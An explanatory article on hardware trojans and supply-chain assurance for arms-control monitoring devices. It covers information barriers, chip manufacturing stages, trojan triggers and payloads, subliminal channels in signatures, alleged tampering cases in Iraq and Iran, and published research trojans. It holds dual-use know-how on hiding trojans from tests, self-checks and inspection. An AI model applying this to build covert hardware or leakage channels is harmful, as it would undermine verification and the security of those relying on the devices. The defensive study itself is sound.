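# Hardware Trojans and Supply-Chain Assurance in Treaty Monitoring Electronics

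## What each party needs from a monitoring device, and how its electronics are made

Treaty monitoring electronics are the radiation detectors, electronic seals, cameras and associated computers that one state uses to check whether another is keeping an agreement. Most work on them concerns nuclear weapons. The instruments have to operate on the inspected state's territory, often next to objects whose design that state keeps secret. The inspected state may suspect that an instrument carries secrets out, and the inspecting state may suspect that somebody has rigged it to report compliance falsely. Both suspicions extend to the chips, because a factory, courier or insider can change a chip in a way that its user cannot see. A hardware trojan is a deliberate, concealed change of this kind. Supply-chain assurance means finding out who made each part, who has handled it since, and whether it still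 matches its design.

The problem stayed fairly small until recently because treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had inspectors verify the destruction of missiles and bombers, not of warheads. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) recount in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* that under New START, the last of these treaties, inspectors could use only simple neutron counters, mostly to confirm that an object contained no nuclear material. New START expired in February 2026, and it never counted tactical, retired or non-deployed warheads, according to Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. A treaty that covered them might need an instrument that measures actual warheads, and the instrument's electronics would then handle some of a state's most closely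 guarded information.

### Host and monitoring party

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, describes each party's role. The host party owns the nuclear material or device and makes a declaration about it, such as that a container holds a warhead. The monitoring party must verify that declaration without observing any sensitive information. In some agreements, a third body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes over part of the monitoring party's work.

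The host certifies a monitoring device to establish that it is safe to use near its weapons and reveals nothing beyond what the treaty allows. The monitoring party needs to know that the device reports the item's true state, and checking this is called authentication. The term causes some confusion because it has other meanings. In computer security it means checking a user's identity, and Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, point out that the IAEA has typically used it for checking data and has called checking equipment "vulnerability assessment".

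In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper, Brotz reduces both processes to one test of whether the equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing else. The second part is much harder to show. An engineer can show that a detector recognises plutonium by putting plutonium in front of it, but no single demonstration shows that it has no other function.

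MacArthur and colleagues observe that the host requires total confidence in certification, while the monitoring party accepts "appropriate" confidence in authentication. They give two reasons why this is less unequal than it sounds. Most such treaties are reciprocal, so a host that takes advantage on one visit will be the inspector on the next. Either party can also veto the design. Reciprocity gives little protection to a state without nuclear weapons, which would inspect but never host. Norway was close to that position when it began developing verification equipment with the United Kingdom in 2007, and it would have had only the veto to rely on.

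### The information barrier and the last private look

Meeting both parties' needs is not very difficult for nuclear waste or spent fuel, because they can look at the same readings and discuss them. They can't do this with a warhead, because the energies of its gamma rays depend on the composition, mass and shape of the material inside. The usual solution is an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that keeps the measurement inside the device and releases only an agreed result. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes one that the two countries built from standard commercial parts. It measures the ratio of two plutonium isotopes and reports only whether that ratio passes an agreed threshold.

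The barrier protects the host's secrets but makes it harder for the monitoring party to tell whether the device is working properly. A physicist who doubts an ordinary detector can look at the raw data, where a misplaced peak or an odd background reveals a fault. With a barrier in place, the physicist sees only a pass or a fail, and a sound device, a broken one and a rigged one can all display a pass. MacArthur and colleagues point out that the barrier also hides from the monitoring party anything that could confirm the declaration. Kouzes and Fuller describe a partial remedy, a device with an open mode that shows full data from harmless test sources and a secure mode that shows only pass or fail. Open mode is good for catching faults but does little against a change that takes effect only in secure mode.

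Kowitt and colleagues describe the result as a shift from verifying the warhead to verifying the barrier. Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that almost thirty years of research had not produced a barrier that a host would allow near classified items and an inspector would also trust.

Each side wants to be the last to inspect the device in private, and on a single device only one of them can be. If the host examines the device, finds it clean and hands it to the monitoring party for a private check, the host can no longer be sure of it, because the monitoring party could have added something. If the host inspects last, the monitoring party has the same concern. Under New START, when inspectors supplied the equipment, they had to send it to the host country thirty days ahead. The host could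 partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with the inspectors present, and it stayed in a host-controlled facility between uses. The parties could accept this for simple neutron counters. The host also has good reason never to let the monitoring party open a device again once it has measured a real warhead, because secret data may remain inside. MacArthur and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by using several identical copies and choosing among them at random.

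They also ask that neither side put a "black box" into the design, meaning any mechanical, electrical or procedural element, open or hidden, that the other party does not fully understand. This rule is hard to follow because few people who use a modern processor fully understand it. Kowitt and colleagues describe circuits with millions of components at a scale of about 50 nanometres, far finer than X-ray imaging can resolve.

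### A detector in ten copies

Suppose two states have agreed to check warhead declarations with a radiation detector. The host brings out a sealed container and declares that it holds a warhead of a certain type. The detector stands about a metre away, measures for a few minutes, then lights a green lamp if the contents match the declaration or a red lamp if they do not. It shows nothing else. The parties have had ten identical copies built.

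In the prototype that Kütt and Glaser made from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s, a gamma ray from the container strikes a crystal of sodium iodide, which gives off a faint flash. A photomultiplier, a tube that amplifies weak light, turns the flash into a voltage pulse whose height depends on the energy of the gamma ray. A converter turns the height into a number, and the processor adds one to the tally for that number. The prototype keeps 256 tallies and stops after 262,144 pulses, which takes two to three minutes at 2,000 pulses a second. The tallies form the spectrum, which must be kept secret.

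The processor then corrects the scale with the help of a known gamma-ray energy, merges the tallies into twelve broad bins and compares them with twelve stored bins, the template, which the parties recorded earlier from an item that both accept as genuine. The comparison is a single sum:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the count in bin i for the container, Tᵢ is the count in the same bin of the template, and the sum runs over all twelve bins. Identical spectra give a sum of zero, and larger differences give a larger sum. If the sum is below a limit the parties negotiated, the green lamp comes on.

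The lamp's output depends on the amplification of the pulses, the tallies, the template, the limit and the lamp's own wiring. In a device with a processor, secret data also passes through memory and leaves traces that are hard to list in full. Kowitt and colleagues built a different kind of detector, a neutron counter with about 500 ordinary components and no processor, largely so that they could identify where the secret data goes. In their circuit, the raw pulses appear in 15 components.

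### From design code to finished board

The processor in the detector reaches the board through a chain of firms, most of which don't know about the treaty. *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* (OECD, for policy makers) and *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describe most of the links.

A chip starts as design code, which describes in a specialised language how the circuit should process its signals. The design firm usually combines code it writes itself with ready-made blocks licensed from other companies. Using software bought from outside suppliers, the firm then translates the code into a netlist, a list of the chip's components and the connections between them. Next, the firm's designers or a contractor produce the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. They do this by arranging thousands or millions of standard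 cells, small pre-drawn circuits that typically come from the library of the factory that will make the chip.

The design firm sends out the layout as a computer file. The factory, or a specialist supplier, uses the file to make masks, the plates that carry each layer's pattern. Other specialists grow silicon crystals and slice them into blank wafers. The factory builds the circuit on the wafer layer by layer, repeatedly adding material, printing the pattern with light through a mask, etching away unneeded material and implanting traces of other elements to set the electrical properties. A factory that does this for other companies is called a foundry, and a firm that designs chips without owning a factory is called "fabless". A packaging contractor often then cuts the finished wafer into single chips, encloses each in a protective case and tests it. A few large manufacturers do everything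 from design to packaging themselves.

In the remaining steps, the detector's builder designs a circuit board, with its own schematic, netlist and layout, and an assembly company solders the chips and other parts onto it. The builder also writes the firmware, the program stored permanently in the device. In the detector, the firmware does the counting, calibrating and comparing.

Each of these steps turns one description of the circuit into another, and something extra can be added at any of them. Brotz proposes checking the steps in order, comparing each output with the last one the parties trust: the schematic with the agreed requirements, the netlist with the schematic, the layout with the netlist. He notes that a party that receives only the finished system can still compare it with the requirements, but that this may be harder and leave more doubt. If a processor is bought from a catalogue,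 neither state is likely to have seen any of the steps before the board.

### Triggers and payloads

A trojan in a chip typically has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it then does. *TrojanLoC* (2025), which presents a method for finding trojans in design code, explains that the trigger responds only to rare inputs or internal states so that the chip behaves normally while its makers verify and test it. If a trigger waits for one particular pattern on 64 signals, a tester trying a billion patterns every second would need more than 580 years to try all 2⁶⁴. Dorschel and colleagues stress that no software update can remove a change in the silicon, so a trojan found later stays in the chip.

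The host fears that a Trojan in the detector could leak information about its warheads. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser consider a device that the inspectors supply, which works inside a shielded enclosure and shows only a single pass or fail result. Even so, they argue, a dishonest device could answer a different question from the agreed one. A green lamp might then mean that the item contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. Each result reveals only one such fact, but ten measurements on warheads of the same type could in principle distinguish about a thousand possibilities. The host has some protection because it knows its own warheads. It expects a green lamp every time, so a run of red lamps on genuine items would make it suspicious.

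Certification also has to catch unintentional information leaks. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warns that a short counting time would indicate a stronger source. The Apple IIe prototype stops at a fixed number of pulses, so anyone who timed the measurement could estimate how strongly the item radiates, unless the device conceals when it has finished.

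The monitoring party fears a trojan whose payload falsifies results. In the simplest version, the host's trojan activates during an inspection and lights the green lamp whatever the container holds. Vavrek and colleagues describe a subtler version, which they implemented in software, though a chip could do the same. During the hours when the host expects an inspection, the device counts a random tenth of the gamma rays twice. The host can then present a warhead with a tenth of its gamma-emitting material missing and, by repeating this over many warheads, build up a hidden stock.

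Someone other than the two states could also tamper with the electronics. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious component could enter even their circuit of common transistors and resistors, at the factory or in shipping, and they leave open how the states should establish where the components came from.

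## Recorded and suspected hidden functions in monitoring equipment

In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that the United States had secretly altered monitoring equipment in Iraq. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which oversaw Iraq's disarmament after the 1991 Gulf War, was the monitoring party, and the United States was a third state that lent it equipment and technicians. According to the newspaper's sources, American intelligence services used this role to listen to the Iraqi army without telling UNSCOM's leaders.

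### The camera relays in Iraq

UNSCOM began monitoring distant sites with cameras in May 1993, and the system eventually covered more than 300 arms installations and research facilities. According to Barton Gellman's *Post* article (1999), the equipment recorded video and logs of electricity use on magnetic tape for three years, and inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio. Relay stations boosted the signal along the way, so inspectors could see distant sites in near real time.

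Gellman's sources said the Americans who installed and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden extra antennas in the structure. These antennas could pick up the microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their infantry and armoured units. A microwave link is a narrow beam that typically runs from hilltop to hilltop, so aircraft and satellites have trouble intercepting it. A ground station near the beam has a better chance, and the Americans placed some of the relays near important junctions of the Iraqi network.

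The system's main designer was a military intelligence engineer who made repeated "maintenance" trips to Iraq between September 1995 and June 1996. He told UNSCOM so little about his work that its director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed with him repeatedly. Washington eventually recalled the colonel. At least two other technicians on loan to UNSCOM worked for the CIA's clandestine service. According to the same sources, the CIA informed UNSCOM's American deputy chairman but not its Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekeus, or his Australian successor, Richard Butler. US officials told Gellman that they had considered the harm exposure would do to international arms control, and had thought discovery unlikely.

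Gellman relied on unnamed government employees and on documents that described the classified operation. His article does not report that anyone opened a relay and found an extra antenna. In January 1999 a senior US official had told reporters that the United States did not place its own agents on UN teams. When Gellman asked again before publishing, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat any categorical denial. CBS News, in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, quoted a White House spokesman who said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM but would not comment on whether UNSCOM had known.

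Ekeus didn't believe the report. He told Gellman that the relays stood outdoors in Iraqi hands, that Iraqi counterintelligence agents were "dismantling these stations all the time", and that they would have noticed anything that didn't belong in a video relay. The claim that host inspection would have worked is the best argument against the report, but its strength depends on what the Iraqis had to compare the stations with. A radio relay is supposed to contain antennas, receivers and amplifiers, so an extra antenna inside the structure would look far less odd than one inside an electronic seal. A technician with an agreed drawing and parts list could have counted the antennas and asked about the extra one, but without those documents he would have had to know what each part was for. If the operation happened, it had also deceived Ekeus, which makes his judgment of it less reliable.

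UNSCOM could have made the same comparison itself, but it relied on a contributing government for design, installation and servicing, all done by the same small team. Some of UNSCOM's technical staff also picked up short radio bursts from the ground that coincided with overflights by American U-2 spy planes, but could not trace them. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions too, and guessed that the Americans were running an eavesdropping operation from the UN's headquarters there. Britain intercepted his message to Tehran, and in May 1997 its signals intelligence agency asked the US National Security Agency (NSA) for an explanation but did not get one. Gellman does not establish that the bursts came from the relays. If they did, a survey of radio emissions around each station could have exposed the hidden function almost two years before the newspaper did.

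The relays are easy to confuse with another operation, code-named Shake the Tree, which used commercial scanners to intercept the low-powered radios Iraq used to direct its efforts to hide weapons from inspectors. The *Post* and *The Boston Globe* disclosed it in January 1999, and the US government confirmed it. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports the administration's position that it had installed the equipment at UNSCOM's request. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the scanners and received the recordings relevant to their work. The complaint was that Washington kept the rest, which covered the security services around Saddam Hussein. An inspection of the scanners would have found nothing wrong, because the dispute was over who used the recordings and for what.

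Inspections had already stopped when the relay report appeared. Iraq had banned weapons inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and UNSCOM's staff left in December, just before American and British air strikes. The cameras had not operated since, and Gellman's sources said the eavesdropping had ceased even earlier. The report could still affect future monitoring. Russia was already calling for UNSCOM's abolition, and Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, expected the charges to strengthen such calls. Butler had announced in February, after the earlier disclosures, that he would not seek another term. Later in March a UN panel recommended monitoring that was, if anything, more intrusive than before, but advised UNSCOM to use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. Springer linked that advice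 to the spying reports. Following it would have changed who installed the equipment, but not necessarily who designed or built it.

### A count of missiles that could give away their positions

The relays allegedly leaked information through extra hardware, which someone could in principle have found by opening them. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, had discovered in 1978 that a device could leak secrets through messages that were correct in every respect.

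In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) recalled that the United States once considered a scheme to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The count would reassure the Soviets that the United States was keeping to a limit, but the locations had to stay secret because a surprise attack could otherwise concentrate on the occupied silos.

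A ScienceBlogs post retelling Simmons's longer 1996 account describes how the scheme would work. The Americans would keep 100 missiles and shuttle them among 1,000 launch sites by truck, with some trucks carrying dummies. Each site would have a sealed unit that destroyed itself if anyone opened it. The unit would contain a transmitter, sensors to detect a missile, and a cryptographic module that the Soviets had built. When the Soviets queried the sites, each unit would send back "missile" or "no missile" with a cryptographic checksum. If more than 100 units sent back "missile", the United States would have broken the agreement.

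The module had to be Soviet because the Americans controlled the sites and, if they could imitate the module, could send "no missile" from a full silo. The Americans had to be sure that the Soviet module sent nothing except the agreed answer. *Information Hiding* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1999), an annotated bibliography that summarises several of Simmons's papers, describes a double encryption in which the message passed through a Soviet cipher and then an American one.

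According to the ScienceBlogs account, experts had already reviewed and approved the scheme by the time it reached Sandia, which was to help with the hardware. Simmons, who had not been asked to review the cryptography, noticed that the Soviets could choose their own cipher and that some ciphers allow more than one valid encryption of the same message. Anderson and Petitcolas name Rabin encryption, in which a message has two. The module could signal an extra bit by choosing between them, and the decrypted answer would be the same. The NSA, which had helped to develop the scheme, replied that the method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. Simmons said that the government eventually dropped the plan because of its cost.

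The leak is a mathematical result that anyone can check, but the silo scheme is known mainly through Simmons's recollections, published in the 1990s, and the NSA's reply is known only from him. His 1996 account includes drawings based on old notes that he no longer understood. A reader of the ScienceBlogs post objected that SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty that the scheme was supposed to serve, did not require cuts in Minuteman missiles, and suggested that Simmons had confused them with a later American missile, the MX Peacekeeper. His first papers on the subject, in the early 1980s, mention treaty verification in general and a nuclear test ban, but not silos. A government prohibition on publishing such work may explain the omission. Anderson and Petitcolas say that he got around it by presenting the problem as two prisoners writing letters under a warden's eye. The leak was a flaw in a planned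 system, and nobody alleges that the Soviet Union built a leaking module.

### How a valid message can carry a hidden bit

Simmons called the hidden route a subliminal channel and worked through the simplest case in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), presented at a 1984 conference.

For example, a sensor on the host's territory might report a 48-bit number. To show that a message is genuine, the parties agree that the sensor will add 16 zeros to the end of each number before encrypting the resulting 64 bits. Only 2⁴⁸ of the 2⁶⁴ possible 64-bit messages end in 16 zeros. The sensor encrypts with a secret key, e, and anyone who has a different key, d, can decrypt the result but cannot use d to encrypt. The monitoring party decrypts each message and accepts it if it ends in 16 zeros.

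The host also has d in advance, so it can decrypt every message before passing it on and confirm that it contains only the expected number. With an older type of cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, the host could forge a message if it had the key in advance. It could therefore receive the key only after each message had gone, and would have to trust the monitoring party until then. Separate keys seem to solve this problem for the host, and they also protect the monitoring party. If the host makes up an encrypted message at random, the chance that it will decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros is 1 in 2¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536.

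Suppose the monitoring party has secretly put two encryption keys, e₁ and e₂, into the sensor. They turn the same number into two different ciphertexts, and the decryption key d turns both back into that number. The sensor uses e₁ to send a hidden 0 and e₂ to send a hidden 1. When a message arrives, the monitoring party decrypts it with d, encrypts the result with each key, and sees which ciphertext matches the message. The host decrypts the same message, finds the number it expected, and lets it through.

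Hiding a bit this way weakens the monitoring party's protection against forgery. Each number now has two acceptable ciphertexts, so 2⁴⁹ of the 2⁶⁴ possible ciphertexts pass the test, and a random forgery succeeds once in 32,768 tries instead of once in 65,536. In general, each hidden bit reduces the strength of authentication by one bit.

Identifying one silo among 1,000 takes ten bits, because ten bits have 1,024 combinations and nine have only 512. If a module with 16 bits of authentication hid all ten in one answer, only six would remain for authentication, and the Americans would have a 1 in 64 chance of forging a "no missile" answer. Hiding one bit in each of ten answers would hardly weaken the protection. The module would also need some way to tell which silo it was in. According to the ScienceBlogs post, the Soviets would supply a number for each site and the Americans would enter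 it into the module there, so a rigged module could perhaps have sent that number back. The post's writer admitted that he could not work out from Simmons's chapter exactly how the leak would have worked.

Digital signatures removed the trade-off. A digital signature is a number attached to a readable message, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and which anyone can check with a public key. In many schemes the signer also picks a new random number for each signature, so a single message has an enormous number of valid signatures. Simmons used the scheme of the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, in which the signature on a message m consists of two numbers, x and y, that satisfy

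m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

Here p is a large public prime, "mod p − 1" means that only the remainder after division by p − 1 counts, u is the signer's secret key, and r is the random number, from which the signer also calculates x. An outsider sees m, x and y but does not know u or r. An accomplice who knows u can calculate r with simple arithmetic. If the signer uses a secret message in place of the random number, the accomplice can read it, and the signature still passes every public check.

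In Simmons's ElGamal example, the signed message is about three times as long as the message itself. One third is the message and one third protects against forgery. Simmons hid data in the otherwise unused third, which could carry as many bits as the open message without weakening the authentication. He reckoned that an outsider would find it as hard to detect this channel as to break the signature scheme. His second example used a different scheme, which another mathematician broke within a week of the conference, but the ElGamal example survived. By 1998 he estimated that the most popular signature schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits, enough to identify twenty silos in one signature.

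Researchers disagreed about how far this applied to the US government's signature standard. Simmons judged it the most hospitable setting for hidden messages he had found, but Anderson and Petitcolas report that Anderson and three colleagues later argued that its design keeps the capacity for hidden messages small.

An accomplice who knows the signer's secret key can also forge the signer's signature, a risk that would deter most people from sharing the key. This risk is not an obstacle in treaty monitoring, because the monitoring party both supplies the signing device and reads what the device sends.

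The host cannot find the channel by reading messages. It could feed the device the same number twice and check whether the ciphertexts differ, but this test would miss a hidden bit that never changes, such as a bit of a silo's position. The test is useless for ElGamal signatures, because an honest signer's signatures also differ every time. The host would have to inspect how the device chooses its keys and random numbers, which is awkward because the host must never see the encryption key. It is easier to deal with the problem at the design stage, by rejecting any cipher or signature scheme that leaves the device a free choice. This may be what the NSA had in mind when it called the leak easy to prevent, and cryptographers have since worked on schemes that remove that choice.

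Both parties would still have to trust the sensor itself. Simmons's later paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, assumes that a working data system exists and that cheating can happen only by forging, altering or resending the data. A sensor rigged to miss a missile would send authentic but false data.

### Iran's claims about the Karaj cameras

In 2021 the IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, faced an accusation about its own equipment. It had four cameras at a workshop in Karaj, Iran, that makes parts for uranium enrichment centrifuges. In February, Iran suspended the additional inspections it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The cameras kept recording, but the IAEA would receive the footage only if the deal was restored, according to *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* in Arms Control Today.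 In June an apparent act of sabotage, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the workshop, and Iran removed the cameras.

Iran then suggested that a foreign power might have hacked the cameras to carry out the attack. Iran cited its investigation of the incident as a reason to keep inspectors out of the workshop, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the idea "absurd" and said nobody could tamper with the cameras. As of mid-December, Iran had offered no evidence for its claim (Daily Sabah, 2021).

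The IAEA also had reason to distrust the cameras, which Iran suspected somebody might have used against it. Iran showed the agency all four, including one that the attack had destroyed, but the footage from that camera was missing. Iran's atomic energy organisation said that the sabotage had destroyed the memory, according to *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021), from Iran's state-run Press TV. The agency doubted that the footage had vanished, as Iran International reported in *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished* (2021). Some observers speculated that Iran was using the gap to divert equipment from the workshop.

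On 15 December the two sides agreed that the IAEA would install new cameras at Karaj, although the agency would still not be able to see what they recorded, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran and IAEA Reach Compromise on Karaj*. Iran insisted on examining one of them first. The head of its atomic energy organisation said that an IAEA inspector would bring the camera and explain to Iranian security and judicial officials how it worked, SpaceWar reported. Four days after the agreement, Iran said that its technical inspection had begun, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021).

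Examining a new camera could not show what the old ones had done in June. Any surviving evidence for or against hacking was in the cameras that Iran had removed. A hacked camera would have needed some link to the outside, so investigators could have looked for altered firmware or a transmitter that was not in the design. They could have worked with the IAEA, which had the design to compare against. Examining one new camera would support conclusions about the rest of its batch only if Iran had picked it at random. No public evidence supports Iran's accusation. Examining one camera also could not prove Grossi's claim that nobody could tamper with them.

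## What a hardware trojan can do and where it can be inserted

An inspector who opens a camera or a relay station to look for tampering needs some idea of where the tampering could be. Security engineers use a threat model, which lists the people who might interfere and what they could do. The simplest way to write one for a monitoring device is to follow its manufacture and ask, at each stage, who has access, what they could change, and whether the change would reach every copy or only some.

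The number of affected copies matters because the two states in the detector example plan to choose among ten copies at random. If a courier alters one detector, somebody who compares it with another copy may notice the difference. If the change is in the processor's layout, all ten detectors contain it, so comparing them will not reveal it.

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, show which firm controls each stage of a chip's design and manufacture. For the whole detector, the list looks roughly like this:

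| Stage | Who has access | What they could change | Copies affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design code | The design firm's engineers; suppliers of licensed blocks | Add a hidden function to the code | All |
| Netlist and layout | The design firm or its layout contractor; makers of the design software | Add or alter components while translating the code | All |
| Masks and wafers | Mask maker; foundry staff | Add a small circuit in empty space, or alter existing transistors | All, if every chip comes from the altered masks |
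| Packaging and chip testing | Packaging contractor | Swap chips, or pass chips that should fail | Some or all |
| Chip distribution | Brokers; couriers | Substitute counterfeit or altered chips | Usually some |
| Board design | The detector's builder | Add a component or connection to the drawings | All |
| Board assembly | Assembly company | Fit an extra or different part | Some or all |
| Firmware | The builder's programmers; whoever loads the program | Alter the counting, the template or the limit | All if the master program changes; some if only the loading does |
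| Storage, transport and use | Host; monitoring party; couriers | Swap a device, or open it and add a part | The copies they handle |

The foundry would probably make all ten processors with the same masks, since the order is so small. In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) assume that an attacker can corrupt some of a device's chips but not all, because the chips come from different vendors and factories. That assumption fails for the ten detectors unless the parties buy from several sources.

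Even if a trusted foundry makes the chips, altered ones could enter the supply chain later, as Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*. They cite the chip broker VisionTech, which US authorities charged in 2010 with selling fake chips, many of them for train brakes, fighter radar and missile control.

### What sets a trojan off

To pose a serious threat, an attacker needs both access to the hardware and a way to activate the trojan at the right moment. The parties to a treaty have very different opportunities to activate one.

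Some trojans have no trigger and are always on. They suit an attacker who will have no later contact with the device, but every test could reveal them. Other trojans respond to a rare input. Behnam (2018), in *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust*, distinguishes triggers that need one particular condition from those that need a sequence of events, which a tester is even less likely to reproduce by accident. The detector's main input is gamma rays, and the host decides what goes into the container, so the host could add a weak source with an unusual energy as a signal to the trojan. The monitoring party does not control the container's contents, but it might supply the detector's calibration source.

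A trojan can also activate after a certain time or number of measurements. If it stays dormant for the first thousand measurements, an acceptance test of a hundred measurements will not reveal it. This trigger needs no contact with the device, but the attacker has to guess the inspection schedule in advance.

Finally, the trigger can be a physical signal, such as a temperature or a radio pulse. Yang and colleagues describe earlier work on trojans that respond to a dip in the supply voltage. The host controls the inspection room's heating and mains supply, so it could easily use either to send a trigger. Running the detector on batteries would prevent the host from using the mains.

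An attacker has to compromise between hiding a trojan from tests and hiding it from microscopes. Yang and colleagues explain that a more elaborate trigger is harder to set off by accident but takes up more of the chip, which makes it easier to find by inspection. They also note that an attacker could tune a trigger to work in only some chips, because manufacturing varies slightly from chip to chip. If ten detectors contained the same trojan, it might operate in only three or four of them, and the attacker would not know which ones without trying them.

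### What a trojan could do to the detector

The payload can leak information, falsify results, weaken cryptographic keys or make the device fail.

To leak information, a rigged chip needs a way to send it out, and Mavroudis and colleagues list radio, sound and light. The detector's secret is 256 tallies, none above 262,144, which fit into about 600 bytes. A transmitter sending only 100 bits a second could broadcast the whole spectrum of a warhead in less than a minute. The monitoring party would still need a receiver nearby, and the host can keep unfamiliar equipment off its site and survey the room for emissions. A payload that stores the tallies in a hidden memory needs no receiver, but it works only if the monitoring party gets the detector back.

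A trojan can falsify a result with a very small change. For instance, the limit is a single stored number, and changing one of its leading binary digits from 0 to 1 could raise it so far that almost any container would pass. A dishonest monitoring party might also want false results, because a red lamp on a genuine warhead would give it grounds to accuse the host of cheating. With ten copies available, the host could ask to repeat the measurement on another, which would help unless the trojan was in all of them.

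The basic detector has no cryptographic keys for a trojan to weaken, but the parties might add some, for example to sign each result or to encrypt the template between visits. The device would then need random numbers to generate the keys. If a trojan makes these numbers predictable to the host, the host can forge signed green results. If it makes them predictable to the monitoring party, that party can decrypt a stored template and learn the warhead's spectrum. The signatures and ciphertexts look normal in both cases.

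A payload that makes the detector fail could give the host a few days' delay while a doubtful container was on site. Electronics also break down on their own, so the host could easily deny causing the failure. Becker and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to make transistors age faster, and note that its designer could not predict the exact time of failure. The parties can make such a failure less useful to the host by agreeing beforehand to keep the container under seal until a second copy of the detector has measured it, although each failure leaves fewer copies to choose from.

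### Trojans that researchers have built

Researchers have had to build their own trojans to find out how small and well hidden one can be. In 2013, Becker and colleagues presented a trojan in a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which supplies numbers for cryptographic keys. The trojan adds no components or wires and changes only the doping, the traces of other elements that a factory implants in the silicon. It alters four of the 32 transistors in each affected storage cell, so that the cell always outputs the same value.

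An untampered random number generator holds 256 unpredictable bits and encrypts one half with the other to produce each 128-bit number. In the version the researchers tested, the trojan fixes 224 of those bits and leaves 32 random. Someone who knows the fixed bits has to try about 4.3 billion possibilities (2³²), which a computer can do quickly. Anyone else faces 2¹²⁸ possibilities, a 39-digit number. The output still looks random because the encryption scrambles it thoroughly.

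The altered generator passed a standard suite of statistical tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Intel's design includes a self-test that runs whenever the processor starts, feeding in a known input and checking a 32-bit summary of the output. The researchers showed that a trojan's designer can choose the fixed bits so that the summary matches the expected value. Intel had left out the usual factory test connections because they could undermine security, so the self-test was the only functional test of that part of the chip.

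The second trojan in "Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" (Becker et al., 2013) leaks an encryption key. It changes the doping in two logic gates of a circuit designed to disguise its power consumption, which keeps attackers from working out the key by measuring the current. In simulation, the altered circuit's current revealed the key to anyone who knew about the change. Several common power-measurement attacks worked no better on the altered circuit than on the original.

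Becker and colleagues worked with layouts and simulations, not manufactured chips, and believed that routine microscope inspection would miss changes to a chip's doping. If so, nobody could verify even one chip as a reference for checking others. Within a year, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can distinguish the types of doping. The team used a special chip with the same kind of alteration, and had to photograph a layer that needs up to 16 times as many images as a wiring layer.

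Doping changes leave little room for a trigger, because the attacker can only alter circuits that already exist. Yang and colleagues made a slightly larger change to get a much better trigger. They had a factory make the OR1200, an open-source processor, with the trojan inside. The trojan occupies less than 0.08% of the chip and needs as little as one added gate among roughly 100,000, whereas an all-digital version took 91 standard cells. The payload gives an ordinary program full control of the processor. The trigger is analog and responds to a gradual buildup of electrical charge rather than a stored number, so the usual digital simulations do not show it.

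The trojan worked in all ten chips the researchers tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five ordinary programs, chosen to exercise different parts of the processor, never set it off. The whole processor drew between 16 and 24 milliwatts when running these programs. The trojan drew at most half a microwatt, which is less than the variation of about three microwatts in the researchers' measurements. They therefore argued that neither normal testing nor power measurement would expose it. They also expected visual inspection to fail, since the added gate looks like any other, but they did not test this. Their argument is weakest where the inspector has the agreed layout, which shows where gates are supposed to be. They recommended monitoring the chip's behaviour while it runs. Other researchers have since built a processor with this kind of monitor and demonstrated it against an analog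 trojan.

Yang and colleagues had produced the layout themselves and knew what each part did, whereas a foundry might have to work out the function of the circuits from the layout alone. They thought this was feasible, and easier if the chip's specification is public. Treaty partners therefore face a tradeoff, because an open design lets both of them check the detector but also helps a foundry attack it.

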